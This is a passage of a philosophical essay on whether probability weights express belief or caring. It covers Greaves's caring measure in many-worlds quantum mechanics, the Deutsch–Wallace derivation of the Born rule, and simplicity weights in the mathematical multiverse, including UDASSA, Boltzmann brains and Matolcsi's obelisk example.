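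Philosophers have found the same gap in arguments for expected utility. These arguments need a premise that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Reality Condition, which holds that anyone whose preferences fit a probability function has those degrees of belief. Several philosophers reject it because a person's preferences can fit a probability function that doesn't describe their beliefs. One response is to define having a degree of belief as having the matching preferences. That definition largely removes the difference between believing and caring, and with it any reason to read probability as caring rather than belief.

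Another response is to bring in facts about belief that don't come from preferences. Joyce (1999) adds a basic relation of "more likely than" to Jeffrey's theory, with its own axioms. This relation and the agent's preferences together fix a single probability function. Joyce calls it "wrong-headed" to try to understand practical reason by reducing the laws of rational belief. If he is right, belief differs from caring in what it does besides guide choice, and a defender of the caring reading has to explain what an agent means when it judges one world more likely than another.

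## Caring about the branches of a quantum measurement

An agent's choices alone cannot settle whether its weights are beliefs or measures of caring, but in one case there seems to be nothing to be uncertain about. If many-worlds quantum mechanics is true, a person about to make a quantum measurement can know that every possible outcome will happen. Quantum theory still assigns a number to each outcome. Hilary Greaves (2003) argues in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that this number can be the degree to which a rational person cares about the branch where the outcome occurs.

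### Probability when every outcome happens

Quantum theory describes an atom by a state that combines the possible results of a measurement, each with its own amplitude. Under the Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, the probability of a result is its squared amplitude. Measuring an atom's spin, for example, gives "up" or "down". If the amplitudes are √(1/3) for up and √(2/3) for down, the probability of down is 2/3. *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes, 2026) points out that physicists have confirmed predictions of this kind to as many as 13 decimal places.

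On the many-worlds view, the measurement divides the world. Parts of the quantum state stop interfering with one another (decoherence), and each part then looks like a world of its own. The branch weight of down is 2/3, but both down and up are certain to happen. Greaves separates two problems. The incoherence problem is how it can make sense to talk of probability when every outcome happens. The quantitative problem is why the probability should equal the branch weight, rather than being 1/2 for each outcome, as one might expect if each happens once. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) still separates the two problems in this way.

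Branch weights are non-negative and sum to 1, but this doesn't make them probabilities. Adlam and Barandes compare them to the fraction of red marbles in a jar where 43 of the 100 marbles are red. That 43% becomes a probability only when someone draws a marble in a way that doesn't favour any colour, and on the many-worlds view nothing draws a branch.

### Greaves's answer to the incoherence problem

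Suppose Alice is about to measure the atom. Afterwards, one of her successors will see up and another will see down. Greaves and her opponents assume that being the same person over time consists in causal and structural links between earlier and later stages, and that the physical facts fix the mental ones. If so, there is no hidden fact about which successor is the real Alice.

The philosopher Simon Saunders had argued that Alice should nevertheless feel uncertain. She can't expect oblivion, because she has two successors, and she can't expect to see both results at once, because nobody will. So she should expect to see one of them without knowing which. David Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, mentions that he defends this view too. (He never published that paper, and he keeps it online with a warning not to assume that he still endorses it.)

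Greaves replies that Alice knows she will see up and will also see down. A person can be uncertain only if she thinks there is a fact she doesn't know, and here there is none. The question "Which one will I become?" wrongly assumes a single successor. Greaves compares it to asking where an electron is when it has no definite location. After the measurement, each successor is uncertain which one she is until she looks at the dial. Greaves accepts that one could base a theory of Alice's choices on this later uncertainty, but thinks that doing so obscures the real reason for them.

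The real reason, on her account, comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is that there will be later people with the right links to oneself. On this view, caring about one's own future is just caring about such people. If Alice will have two of them, she has the same reason to care about each as anyone has to care about a single future self. Many actual successors can therefore play the role in decision theory that many possible successors usually play.

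In an example from Greaves, Alice can sign a form before the measurement. If she signs, the successor who sees up will have to eat olives, which she hates, and the successor who sees down will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Suppose the utilities are −1 for olives, 0 for nothing and 1 for chocolate. With degrees of caring of 1/3 for up and 2/3 for down, signing is worth −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3, so Alice signs. Someone uncertain about the outcome would do the same calculation with probabilities, but Alice signs because she cares twice as much about the successor who sees down as about the one who sees up.

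Greaves calls these degrees of caring a "caring measure". She is willing to call them probabilities because she thinks probability is defined by its role in rational action, and she regards any further dispute as verbal. She also conjectures that an agent who cares in this way could treat experiments as evidence for many-worlds theory, though she leaves the question open.

### Why caring should match the branch weights

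Nothing so far requires Alice to care about down to degree 2/3. The physicist David Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, tried to prove that she must. He considers games in which a player receives a payoff that depends on the result of a quantum measurement. The value of a game is the certain payoff that the player finds exactly as good as playing. He doesn't assume that a rational player maximises expected utility, since that would bring in probability from the start. He assumes instead that

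- a player who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
- two separate payoffs are worth the same to the player as a single payoff equal to their sum;
- replacing part of a game with something of equal value leaves the value of the whole game unchanged;
- if one side of a game is worth V, the opposite side, which pays whatever the first side receives, is worth −V.

Suppose a game pays 10 if an atom is measured as up and 2 if it is measured as down, and the two branches have equal weight. Let V be the value of this game. The player on the opposite side gets −10 on up and −2 on down, which is worth −V. If that player also receives 12 whatever happens, they end up with 2 on up and 10 on down, which is worth 12 − V. This is the original game with the payoffs swapped. If swapping payoffs between branches of equal weight does not change the value, then 12 − V = V, so V = 6. The player therefore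 values the game at the average of the two payoffs, as if each result had a probability of 1/2. The argument would fail with unequal weights, because the swapped game would then start from a different quantum state.

We get the result for four equal branches by replacing each payoff in a two-branch game with another two-branch game. For three equal branches paying a, b and c, let W be the value of the game, and add a fourth branch of the same weight that pays W. The enlarged game is worth W, because the original game and the added branch are each worth W. By the four-branch result it is also worth (a + b + c + W)/4, so W = (a + b + c)/3.

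The case of unequal weights reduces to the case of equal ones. Suppose the atom has weights of 1/3 for up and 2/3 for down, and the game pays 3 on up and 9 on down. The experimenter links the atom to a second system, so that down can come with either of two further results and up with only one. This gives three combined results, each with a weight of 1/3. The second system pays a small bonus, which is +1 or −1 after down and 0 after up. By the equal-weight case, the ±1 is worth 0, so the player is indifferent to adding it. The three equal branches then pay 10, 8 and 3, and the game is worth 21/3 = 7. This equals 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 3, as the Born rule requires. Deutsch handles irrational weights by bounding them between rational ones.

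Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999) objected in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* that the derivation fails because it contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. Wallace reconstructed the proof and identified two unstated assumptions, but Greaves agrees with him that neither is directly about probability. The first, which she considers obvious, is that preferences are about physical situations and not the mathematics that describes them. The second is measurement neutrality.

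### Measurement neutrality

Measurement neutrality means that a rational agent doesn't care how a device measures a quantity, as long as the state, the quantity and the payoffs are the same. Deutsch's argument for unequal weights needs this assumption because he works out the value of a game in which the experimenter uses a second system, then gives the same value to a game in which the experimenter measures the atom directly.

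An agent who cares equally about every branch, a position Greaves calls Egalitarianism, will object to this step. With the second system, there are three branches with payoffs of 9, 9 and 3, so the Egalitarian values the game at 7. With a direct measurement, there are two branches with payoffs of 9 and 3, so the Egalitarian values it at 6.

Alice's indifference to the device would be easier to defend if she were uncertain which single successor she would become. Wallace points out that on the uncertainty view, an agent must be indifferent to extra branching as long as every successor gets the same reward, because the agent is sure of that reward either way. But Greaves has given up the uncertainty view. If all the successors are real and Alice cares about them all, the number who get the larger payoff seems a reasonable thing to care about, unlike the colour of a hidden component inside the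 device. Greaves thinks that insisting a rational agent must ignore that number begs the question against the Egalitarian.

### Why counting branches fails

Greaves nevertheless rejects Egalitarianism, because it requires a definite number of branches and there isn't one. Decoherence picks out the branches only approximately, and a slightly different division of the quantum state can greatly change their number without changing the total weight of each outcome. How finely to divide the state is also arbitrary. If the division is too fine, the branches interfere with one another, and if it is too coarse, a single branch contains visibly different events. Much branching is continuous, because it often depends on an object's position, so it doesn't produce separate branches that could be counted.

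Wallace shows that branch counting has a problem even in an imaginary universe where branches are distinct and have no weights. Suppose a coin toss splits the world in two, and a second toss then splits only the heads branch. Equal care at the first split gives heads 1/2. Suppose instead that a single event splits the world into three branches, two of them labelled heads. Equal care then gives heads 2/3. If the reward comes later and no trace remains of how the splitting happened, the two cases lead to exactly the same future, yet the agent must value a bet on heads differently in each.

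The Egalitarian could try to avoid this by counting only the final branches. But Wallace objects that branching never stops, so an agent who cares about the number of branches would have to work out how much branching will occur over the entire lifetime of the universe before deciding anything.

Weights avoid the contradiction because a branch's weight equals the sum of the weights of its parts. If each toss splits the weight equally, the two-toss case leaves one tails branch of weight 1/2 and two heads branches of weight 1/4 each. An equal three-way split leaves three branches of weight 1/3 each. The two cases are physically different futures, so the agent may value them differently.

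Some physicists still defend branch counting but change which branches are counted. *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025) builds on Robin Hanson's proposal that worlds with very small amplitudes get "mangled" and only the surviving worlds should be counted. The number of surviving worlds with each outcome is then supposed to match the Born rule. This approach needs a physical mechanism that removes small worlds, whereas Greaves and Wallace use only the weights that quantum theory already contains.

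### Accepting the weights as a principle of care

The failure of Egalitarianism doesn't prove measurement neutrality. Greaves thinks neutrality is true but no more obvious than the conclusion it is supposed to support. Her fallback is to accept, more or less as a primitive principle, that a rational person cares about her successors in proportion to their branch weights.

She defends this by comparing it with ordinary self-interest. If personal identity is nothing more than causal and structural links, why should a person care about later people who have those links to her? Greaves thinks there is no deeper answer: this is just what self-interest is. Evolution explains why people have the attitude, since those who lacked it tended to die out, but doesn't give anyone who lacks it a reason to adopt it. In the same way, a person could consistently refuse to care about branch weights. Such people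 would tend to die out in high-weight branches, but that wouldn't matter to them. Greaves also allows Alice to say there is "more" of the successor who sees down, as long as she doesn't conclude that the other successor is less real.

The lack of good alternatives also supports the principle. For example, squaring the branch weights and rescaling them gives advice that depends on how someone describes the branches. With weights of 1/3 for up and 2/3 for down, the squares are 1/9 and 4/9, so down gets 0.8. But if one describes the down branch more finely, as two branches of weight 1/3, all three squares are 1/9 and down gets 2/3. Greaves concludes that the remaining alternatives are arbitrary lists of preferences with no general rule behind them.

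She therefore takes the Deutsch–Wallace proof to show only that people who accept the Born rule have a coherent set of preferences, not that everyone must accept the rule.

### Wallace's reply

Wallace draws a stronger conclusion from the proof, that every rational agent must be indifferent to branching. He argues that a rational agent can't care about the number of successors because that number is meaningless, not just hard to find out. He compares caring about the number of branches to wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. Nobody could act on such a wish, so it is doubtful whether anyone really has it.

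He also argues for equal care without assuming measurement neutrality. An agent chooses between a bet that pays $1,000 if a particle decays and one that pays $1,000 if it doesn't. The payment process erases every record of whether the particle decayed and which bet the agent chose. If the two branches have equal weight, both bets lead to the same total state, in which the agent has the money in one branch and doesn't in the other. The bets differ only for a fraction of a second, which the agent doesn't care about, so the agent should be indifferent between them. The agent also doesn't mind the erasure, so the bets are equally good without it. If the weights are unequal, the total states differ and the argument doesn't apply.

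The philosopher Huw Price, in *Probability in the Everett World*, imagines someone called Heretic who isn't persuaded. She agrees that an atom's up and down branches have equal weight, but bets as if the weights were 1/3 and 2/3. She applies a fixed transformation to every quantum state and then uses the Born rule on the result, except for outcomes that are certain or impossible. Unlike the Egalitarian, she doesn't need to count branches. She prefers a bet on down to a bet on up even if all the records will vanish, because she values winning through down twice as much.

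Heretic is harder to understand if her weights are degrees of caring. After the erasure, nothing distinguishes the winner who came through down from the winner who would have come through up, so she can only be preferring one history to another that leads to the same future. Caring so much about that is strange but not inconsistent. Wallace excludes it by assuming that an agent is indifferent between two futures that are identical from some early time onwards, and Price replies that this assumption already favours one side of the dispute.

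Price adds that if only the total state matters, an agent should be indifferent between winning and losing a bet, since the winner and the loser belong to the same total state. Wallace can answer that his principle is about choosing between bets, and that a loser can't choose to become the winner. Still, the objection shows that evaluating the whole set of branches before a measurement differs from evaluating one's own branch afterwards.

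### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent work is divided over whether to start with rational agents or with physics. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* contrasts approaches that bring in probability from outside quantum theory with approaches that look for something inside the theory that already behaves as the Born rule describes. If the theory contains no such thing, one can add the Born rule as a postulate, as Vaidman does. Greaves's fallback also adds a postulate, but hers is a rule about what to care about.

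*The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) proves that, among weights on the parts of a quantum state that contain lasting records, only the Born weights remain stable when those parts are divided more finely. The proof uses no assumptions about betting or rational choice. The result could strengthen Greaves's case that there are no good alternatives to the Born weights, but it isn't meant to establish how agents should divide their credence, and it gives them no reason to care about the weights.

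Adlam and Barandes argue that no approach can work. They ask why anyone should accept the rationality principles in the Deutsch–Wallace proof. The usual answer is that following them makes success more probable, but one can't give that answer before one has a notion of probability. There will also be branches in which people who constantly violate the principles keep succeeding. Adlam and Barandes call these people "Costanza agents", after the *Seinfeld* character who prospers by doing the opposite of what his instincts tell him.

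Defenders of the proof sometimes reply that anyone who ignores the Born rule will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Adlam and Barandes answer that the loss isn't guaranteed, because in some branches the opponent spontaneously fails to carry out the scheme. Dismissing those branches as improbable assumes the conclusion, and dismissing them because their amplitudes are tiny requires explaining where the threshold lies and why amplitude matters.

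Greaves could tell a would-be Costanza agent that she herself cares mostly about the branches where such behaviour fails. This explains her own choice but won't persuade someone who doesn't already care in proportion to the weights. She accepts this limit, since she doesn't claim an argument could compel everyone.

Adlam and Barandes also reject a primitive rule that credences must match branch weights. They object that people hold beliefs for reasons, and that such a rule gives a skeptic no reason to follow it. This objection has less force against a rule about caring, because self-interest may not rest on any further reason either. Their other objections apply better to a rule about caring. They argue that a basic principle of rationality should apply in many possible worlds, but this one refers to squared amplitudes, which most possible worlds don't contain. They also argue that if scientists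 may simply lay down such principles, two of them could lay down conflicting ones, with no way to test which is right.

Adlam and Barandes expect attempts to find a uniquely rational prior to face the same difficulty. Dai's argument from arbitrariness starts from a similar suspicion about priors, but he takes it as a reason to interpret the weights as degrees of caring. Adlam and Barandes instead take the failure in quantum mechanics as a reason to reject many worlds.

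### Successors and excluded branches

Greaves's weights apply to branches within a possible world, while an updateless agent's prior weights apply to whole possible worlds. All the branches of a quantum history belong to one possible world, so branch weights enter the updateless formula through the utility of that world, U(w, π). If a world has a prior weight of 0.6 and a branch within it has a weight of 1/3, the value of what happens in that branch has a weight of 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 in the total, provided that value adds up across branches. The Deutsch–Wallace proof, if it works, determines the branch weight of 1/3 but not the prior weight of 0.6.

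The two kinds of caring also differ in scope. Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with a quantum coin whose branches have equal weight. The prize is in the up branch, and the request for $100 is in the down branch. Before the measurement, Alice cares equally about both successors, so she favours a policy of paying.

The Alice who saw down must now decide whether to pay. All of her successors will be in the down branch, and paying makes each of them $100 poorer. The Alice who saw up is linked to the same earlier Alice, but she isn't a future self of the Alice who saw down. Greaves says explicitly that the relation of being the same person over time doesn't hold between the two. So the Alice who saw down has no self-interested reason to pay, and if she cares only about her successors, she keeps the money. An updateless agent still gives the up branch half of the total weight, and pays.

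Greaves's account allows Alice to care about people in other branches, just as she might care about strangers. She would then have a reason to pay, but not the one that Greaves takes from Parfit, which depends on causal links between a person now and her successors. In Nesov's original game, the coin isn't quantum, and the player who sees heads lives in a different possible world. No causal links run from one possible world to another, so an updateless agent needs some other reason to care about that player.

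## Weighting every mathematical world by simplicity

Physics assigns weights to branches but not to whole possible worlds. An agent most needs weights for worlds if the mathematical multiverse is real, because there would then be infinitely many worlds and every act would have infinitely many good and bad effects.

### Why the weights need a finite total

If every mathematical structure exists, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has copies in infinitely many worlds who make the same choice for the same reasons. Carrying the umbrella keeps infinitely many copies dry and inconveniences infinitely many others. Suppose each dry copy counts as +1 and each inconvenienced copy as −1. If we add them alternately (1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …), the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever. If we add two gains for every loss, it grows without limit, and if we add two losses for every gain, it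 falls without limit. Each order eventually includes every copy, so the sum has no definite value.

Matolcsi, who gave the Bigfoot example, discusses a similar puzzle in a second 2026 post. Imagine two endless grids of houses with four occupants each. In the first grid, three of the four are happy in every house, and in the second, only one is. The first seems better. But both grids contain infinitely many people of each kind, so we could turn one into the other just by moving people between houses.

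Weights remove the ambiguity. Suppose the first house has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, and each house's weight is divided equally among its four occupants. If a happy person counts as +1 and an unhappy one as −1, the first grid is worth 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5 and the other −0.5. In general, if the weights sum to 1 and every utility is between −M and M for some limit M, the weighted sum is also between −M and M and doesn't depend on the order of adding. The drawback is that the total now depends on who lives where. If a happy person in the tenth house swaps places with an unhappy person in the first, the total rises even if neither of them feels any different.

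Matolcsi thinks that someone who believes in only one real world also needs to weight hypotheses, because there are infinitely many about what that world is like. For example, it might stay dry today because a hippo is about to drink all the water in the clouds, or because a giraffe is. People can't decide whether to take an umbrella by counting such hypotheses.

### The universal distribution

Equal weights can't sum to 1 over infinitely many worlds, so the usual proposal is to give simpler worlds more weight, using the universal distribution, which grew out of work by the mathematicians Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin.

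The definition uses a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. The weight of a world is the probability that this machine generates it when fed a random program, with each bit chosen by a fair coin toss. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/2¹⁰, and a particular 20-bit program with probability 1/2²⁰. If these are the only programs that generate worlds A and B respectively, then A has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of B. When several programs generate the same world, their probabilities add up, so B would need 1,024 different 20-bit programs to match A.

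The programs have to be self-delimiting, meaning no program is the beginning of a longer one. The weights of all programs then sum to at most 1. Some random programs never generate anything, so the total is less than 1 and we rescale the weights to sum to 1.

This distribution also keeps worlds with our laws plus an arbitrary exception from outweighing the orderly ones. Suppose a program consists of the laws, then one bit that marks whether an exception follows, then a description of the exception if there is one. The orderly world gets half the weight of all the programs that begin with these laws. The worlds with exceptions share the other half, however many there are, because each extra bit in an exception's description halves its weight.

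The computer scientist Hal Finney defended the universal distribution on a mailing list about theories in which everything exists. In *Summary of UDASSA*, he calls it perhaps the only natural choice because it is "dominant", meaning that it gives every object at least a fixed fraction of the weight that a rival distribution of the same general kind would give it.

The choice of machine can greatly change a world's weight. If a 30-bit program makes machine M imitate machine N, then any program for N becomes a program for M that is 30 bits longer. M therefore gives every world at least 1/2³⁰, or about a billionth, of the weight that N gives it. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, doubted that such a bound is good enough, because two machines can't both be right about a coin if one makes heads more likely and the other makes tails more likely. He hoped that one machine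 would some day emerge as the obvious unit, but thought this relatively unlikely. He also pointed out that nobody can calculate the weights exactly, only approximate them.

Even after choosing a machine, we have to interpret a program's output. In *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks what fraction of the mathematical multiverse consists of worlds that contain nothing but a single cube. We could add up the weights of all the programs that output a cube, but we would have to decide whether a cube needs faces or only edges and corners, and how to read a cube from a string of bits. We would also have to decide whether two programs that describe the same cube describe one world or two identical ones.

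### Garrabrant's preferences without existence

In *Preferences without Existence* (2014), Garrabrant uses an imaginary conversation to explain why he rejects an objective measure over the multiverse. One speaker, A, describes a simulation of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. Creatures have evolved in it, and one has worked out how to build a device that would destroy their universe. The other speaker, B, hopes they survive.

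A then changes the story so that the project is secret and B will never learn what happens. B still hopes the creatures survive. Next, A says the project has been cancelled and nobody is running the simulation. B's hope doesn't change, because it was about what the rules lead to, whether or not anyone works it out. When A says that the rules take millions of bits to describe, B still hopes the creatures survive, "but not nearly as much". B thinks life is more important and more beautiful when it arises from simple beginnings, and would think so even if our universe were the only thing that existed.

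A objects that without a concept of existence, B can't use a simplicity prior to work out which worlds are likely to exist. B replies that this isn't necessary, since maximising utility weighted by simplicity leads to the same decisions. Suppose an agent's observations fit both world X, which has a 10-bit program, and world Y, which has a 20-bit program, and that an act would gain 1 unit of utility in X and lose 500 in Y. The weighted total is 1/1,024 − 500/1,048,576, which is positive, so Garrabrant would choose the act. Someone who thinks simple worlds are more likely to exist would be about 99.9% confident of being in X and would also choose it. Both would refuse if the loss in Y were more than 1,024.

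A still feels that expecting simple things differs from caring more about the cases where they happen, and asks why we find ourselves in a simple world. B answers that calling this unlikely already assumes a measure of how much each world exists.

Under Garrabrant's weights, beings whose world takes 20 fewer bits to describe count for about a million times as much. Several readers objected to the moral side of this view. One argued that people are the same high-level things whatever physics they run on, so it makes little sense to care less about some of them because they "run on uglier physics". Another said that his own values don't work like that and that he ought to help people in complicated worlds if he could.

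Dai suggested a way to avoid what he called "physics racism". Suppose someone wants to care equally about all computations. Each program is written on an infinite tape of bits, and the person splits their care equally between tapes that start with 0 and tapes that start with 1, then splits each share equally by the second bit, and so on. A simple program uses only the first few bits and never reads the rest. All the tapes that begin with a given 10-bit program therefore generate the same world, and together they receive 1/1,024 of the total care. The tapes that begin with a given 20-bit program receive 1/1,048,576. The weights are the same as before, but simple worlds matter more because there are more copies of them.

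"More copies" has to mean a larger share of the tapes, because infinitely many tapes begin with each program and counting can't distinguish the two sets. Halving the care at each bit determines the shares, so this description may sound fairer but still depends on how care is assigned. Garrabrant agreed with the calculation but said he wouldn't call it "more copies", since the only measure on the copies is the one he himself assigns.

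One reader told Garrabrant that his weights, however he justified them, would need a finite total if he wanted to compare policies over the whole multiverse. Garrabrant called this a great point but answered that a finite mind can consider only finite pieces of the multiverse. He found this limit sad but not arbitrary, because it restricts his own caring and not what exists.

### Weighting the moments within a world

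Weighting worlds by simplicity doesn't guarantee a finite total if their populations can be unlimited. Suppose there is a world for each whole number k, with a weight of 1/2ᵏ and 2ᵏ inhabitants, and an act benefits every inhabitant by 1. Each world then adds 1 to the weighted total, so the total is infinite. The problem is worse with real programs, because a short program can generate a population far larger than 2ᵏ, and some generate populations that never stop growing. Even a single infinite world with simple laws makes both the benefits and the drawbacks of an umbrella infinite.

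UDASSA deals with this by weighting observer-moments instead of whole worlds. The name combines the universal distribution with the absolute self-selection assumption. Under this assumption, you reason as if your present moment of experience were picked at random from all observer-moments, in proportion to their weights. Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, listed the idea among several ways to weight what he called observer-instants. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, presented it as his favourite theory.

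Finney suspects that the shortest program for an experience like ours has two parts: one generates a universe in which observers evolve, and the other finds one of them and outputs that observer's experience. If the first part takes 10 bits and the second takes 20, this program gives the observer-moment a weight of 1/2³⁰. The codes for locating observers are self-delimiting too, so their weights sum to at most 1. All the observer-moments in this world therefore share at most 1/1,024 of the total weight, even if there are infinitely many of them. An act that benefits everyone in the world by 1 adds at most 1/1,024 to the weighted total of benefits.

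Paul Christiano proposed the same weights in 2011 in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, before learning that Dai had thought of them first. One reader objected that the theory should favour solipsism, because describing your thoughts alone can't take more information than describing a universe and then pointing to your thoughts inside it. Christiano answered that a direct description of a brain is extremely long, but the laws of physics plus directions to the brain can be short. The reader was not fully convinced, because directions can also be long. In a library of every possible book, for example, giving a book's location takes as much information as copying out the book.

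Finney saw a problem with many-worlds quantum mechanics. History splits so often that the directions for finding one observer among all the branches take an enormous number of bits, which shrinks each observer's weight almost to zero. Finney considered the possibility that most of our weight comes from worlds that don't split, in which a short program produces apparently random quantum results. A small number fed into the program would then have settled, before the Big Bang, every chance event that led to our existence.

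Matolcsi thinks a better version of the theory avoids this. It weights rules for drawing observer-moments at random, rather than programs that output one particular observer-moment. "Follow the quantum laws and draw a branch in proportion to its branch weight" is a short rule, so it gets a substantial weight. After 1,000 measurements with two equally weighted results each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ branches, each with 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the rule's weight. Together they have all of it, and nearly all of them contain patternless results. It is therefore unsurprising to find yourself in such a branch, and you don't have to suppose that a hidden program produced the results. The same reasoning applies to a constant of nature whose digits follow no pattern.

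Dai told Christiano that he had given up UDASSA in favour of updateless decision theory. One of his objections was that the universal distribution gives no weight to worlds that no computer could generate, although nobody can be certain that such worlds don't exist. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) called UDASSA flawed but useful as a stepping stone towards a more general account of rationality.

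### Boltzmann brains

The theory's supporters often cite its treatment of Boltzmann brains as a success. Physicists think the universe will probably end in heat death, a state in which atoms drift without order. Very rarely, some of these atoms may come together by chance to form a working brain with your memories and experiences. If heat death lasts forever, there will be infinitely many such brains but only finitely many ordinary ones. If you count all these brains equally, you should conclude that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

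In his second post, Matolcsi first argued that UDASSA gives practically no weight to all the chance copies of a brain combined. The time before a particular brain forms by chance grows exponentially with the number of atoms in it, so stating the exact moment takes a number of bits roughly proportional to the number of atoms, and a brain has very many atoms.

A reader pointed out that the Boltzmann brain has a much shorter description, which is to locate the ordinary brain and then find its first exact copy in the heat death. This takes only a few bits more than describing the ordinary brain, so the two weights differ by a constant factor. Matolcsi accepted the correction and edited the post. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the Boltzmann brain has about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. He considers this a large improvement over almost certainly being a Boltzmann brain,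 and since you can do very little for such a brain, the possibility of being one should hardly affect your decisions.

The same reader still worried about the size of the gap, because a difference of only 20 bits depends on the machine. On some machines, a program searches the heat death by default and needs extra bits to leave it out, so the Boltzmann brain gets more weight. More observations wouldn't change this, since both brains have the same experiences. Matolcsi also thinks it unreasonable to give Boltzmann brains even a millionth of the weight for this reason, and would rather reject such reasoning by fiat.

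The version of UDASSA with random drawing handles Boltzmann brains differently. One simple rule draws moments evenly from the first 100 billion years of the universe, which contain practically no Boltzmann brains. Another draws them from a vastly longer period, in which most brains are Boltzmann brains. Both rules get appreciable weight, but the great majority of Boltzmann brains experience chaotic noise instead of an ordered world. An updateless agent can use this fact without conditioning on what it sees. The part of its policy that covers ordered experiences matters almost entirely to ordinary observers, so the agent should choose that part for their sake.

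The post *Boltzmann Brains and Within-model vs. Between-models Probability* finds the appeal to location bits attractive but notes that it conflicts with the usual understanding of Occam's razor. When physicists prefer simpler theories, they count the complexity of the laws, not the difficulty of specifying where in the universe you are.

### Reality fluid or caring

Everything so far works the same way whether the weights measure reality or how much an agent cares. In Finney's account they measure something basic about the world, and the universal distribution is all he assumes to exist. An observer in that account should expect to have a relatively high weight because such observers make up more of reality. On the caring reading, an observer's weight measures only how much the agent cares about that observer.

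Matolcsi doesn't believe in reality fluid, because no observation could reveal how it is distributed. If the other side of his room had very little of it, he wouldn't notice when he walked there. At most, he could infer that his present moment probably has a relatively large amount, but he couldn't conclude much from that one data point.

He rejects even that inference, for two reasons. First, someone living in a moment with little reality fluid may still affect later moments that have a lot, and might make bad decisions for everyone later on if they assumed their own moment had a lot. Second, we may be living in a simulation. The fluid might be concentrated in worlds with seven spatial dimensions, whose inhabitants happen to simulate many three-dimensional worlds like ours. We would then learn from our experience what simulators are interested in, but very little about where the fluid is.

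The best reply is that the weights affect what we should expect to see. Finney lists eight predictions. For example, our laws and initial conditions should fit into a relatively short program, and there shouldn't be a much simpler program that produces observers almost as easily. The universe shouldn't be much larger than observers like us require, because a larger universe makes each observer harder to find. There shouldn't be vastly more aliens than humans, or vastly more people in the future than are alive today, since a randomly drawn observer-moment would then probably belong to one of them. Christiano proposed checking mathematically whether the weights reproduce the quantum probabilities. If they don't, he would tentatively reject this version of the multiverse.

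One moment can also contain more evidence than Matolcsi allows. A physicist who remembers 1,000 measurements has all those memories now, and some distributions of reality fluid make such a set of memories far more probable than others do. Dai was more sceptical in 1998. He wrote that probabilities about what "I" will observe are not testable predictions, because he only ever has his present experience and his memories. But people testing ordinary theories have nothing more than that either, so his objection would rule out most of science too.

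The predictions follow from the weights only if we also assume that we are typical observers, an assumption Matolcsi rejects. Finney conceded that many-worlds quantum mechanics describes a universe far larger than his theory favours. A reader of Christiano's post added that choosing a different description language could make the theory fit almost any laws of physics. Aaronson holds that without an agreed measure, we cannot use the mathematical multiverse to predict what we will see next, which he regards as a sign that the subject has moved from physics into metaphysics.

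If the predictions succeed anyway, they would support the universal distribution over other distributions of reality fluid, and an agent who believes in the fluid would have reason to revise any weights that differ from that distribution. An agent who treats the weights as how much it cares about each world wouldn't have to revise them, because discovering which observers are typical doesn't determine which observers matter.

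Matolcsi finally argues that even if reality fluid exists, each person still has to decide how much to care about the places that have more of it. He sees no reason to keep an unobservable quantity in the theory when people's preferences have to settle the question anyway. A defender can answer that reality is not an arbitrary thing to care about. Most people care about real suffering and not about suffering in a novel, and if suffering could be more or less real, caring in proportion would be a natural extension. One of Garrabrant's readers said that he would care about things differently if he discovered that all possibilities existed equally, so what exists makes a practical difference to him.

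Matolcsi also finds the weights easier to change once he drops reality fluid. If they are only his preferences, he can depart from the universal distribution where it would give more weight to a civilisation for making itself easier to describe.

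## Whether the weights may be chosen freely

If prior weights only express how much an agent cares about each world, logic doesn't require the agent to care most about simple worlds. The weights still have to sum to 1, but very different weightings meet that condition. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), the last post in his sequence, Matolcsi imagines ranking worlds by how dramatic they are and giving the most dramatic a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. He finds this about as compelling as weighting by simplicity.

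Drama is hard to define, but Matolcsi replies that he already tries to maximise goodness, which is no more precise. The scheme also needs a most dramatic world to start from. If there is always a more dramatic world, no world gets the weight of 1/2. Simplicity avoids this problem because some program is always the shortest and only finitely many programs share any given length. But this technical advantage doesn't give us a reason to care more about simple worlds.

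### Obelisks and written worlds

Matolcsi's case against strict simplicity weights begins with UDASSA, in which a moment gets more weight if a shorter program can locate it. Suppose a universe contains about a trillion civilisations, so that picking out one of them takes about 40 bits. Picking out the one with the largest golden obelisk might take only 20 bits. A civilisation that built the largest obelisk would then multiply its weight by 2²⁰, so a party around the obelisk would matter about a million times as much as the same party held before it was built.

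Every other civilisation would have the same reason to build an obelisk, and Matolcsi expects them to put their resources into a contest that only one can win. He grants that the race might do some good at first, by moving weight from lifeless rock to inhabited planets. He also grants that distant civilisations might agree to limit it, though he expects some to cheat. The obelisk is a joke, and he thinks a real race would more likely involve huge computations that are easy to describe.

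One reader suggested Schmidhuber's speed prior, which penalises programs for their running time as well as their length. Matolcsi doubted that it would help, because the penalty is only the logarithm of the running time. A civilisation that appears twice as late as another loses one bit, and a bigger obelisk could easily make up for that.

His other case concerns people who live in a universe with simple laws but a limited supply of usable energy. They design a better world with infinite time and resources, and add uploaded copies of their brains to the program that describes it. They can't run this program because that would take forever, but they can print it and paste copies all over the galaxy.

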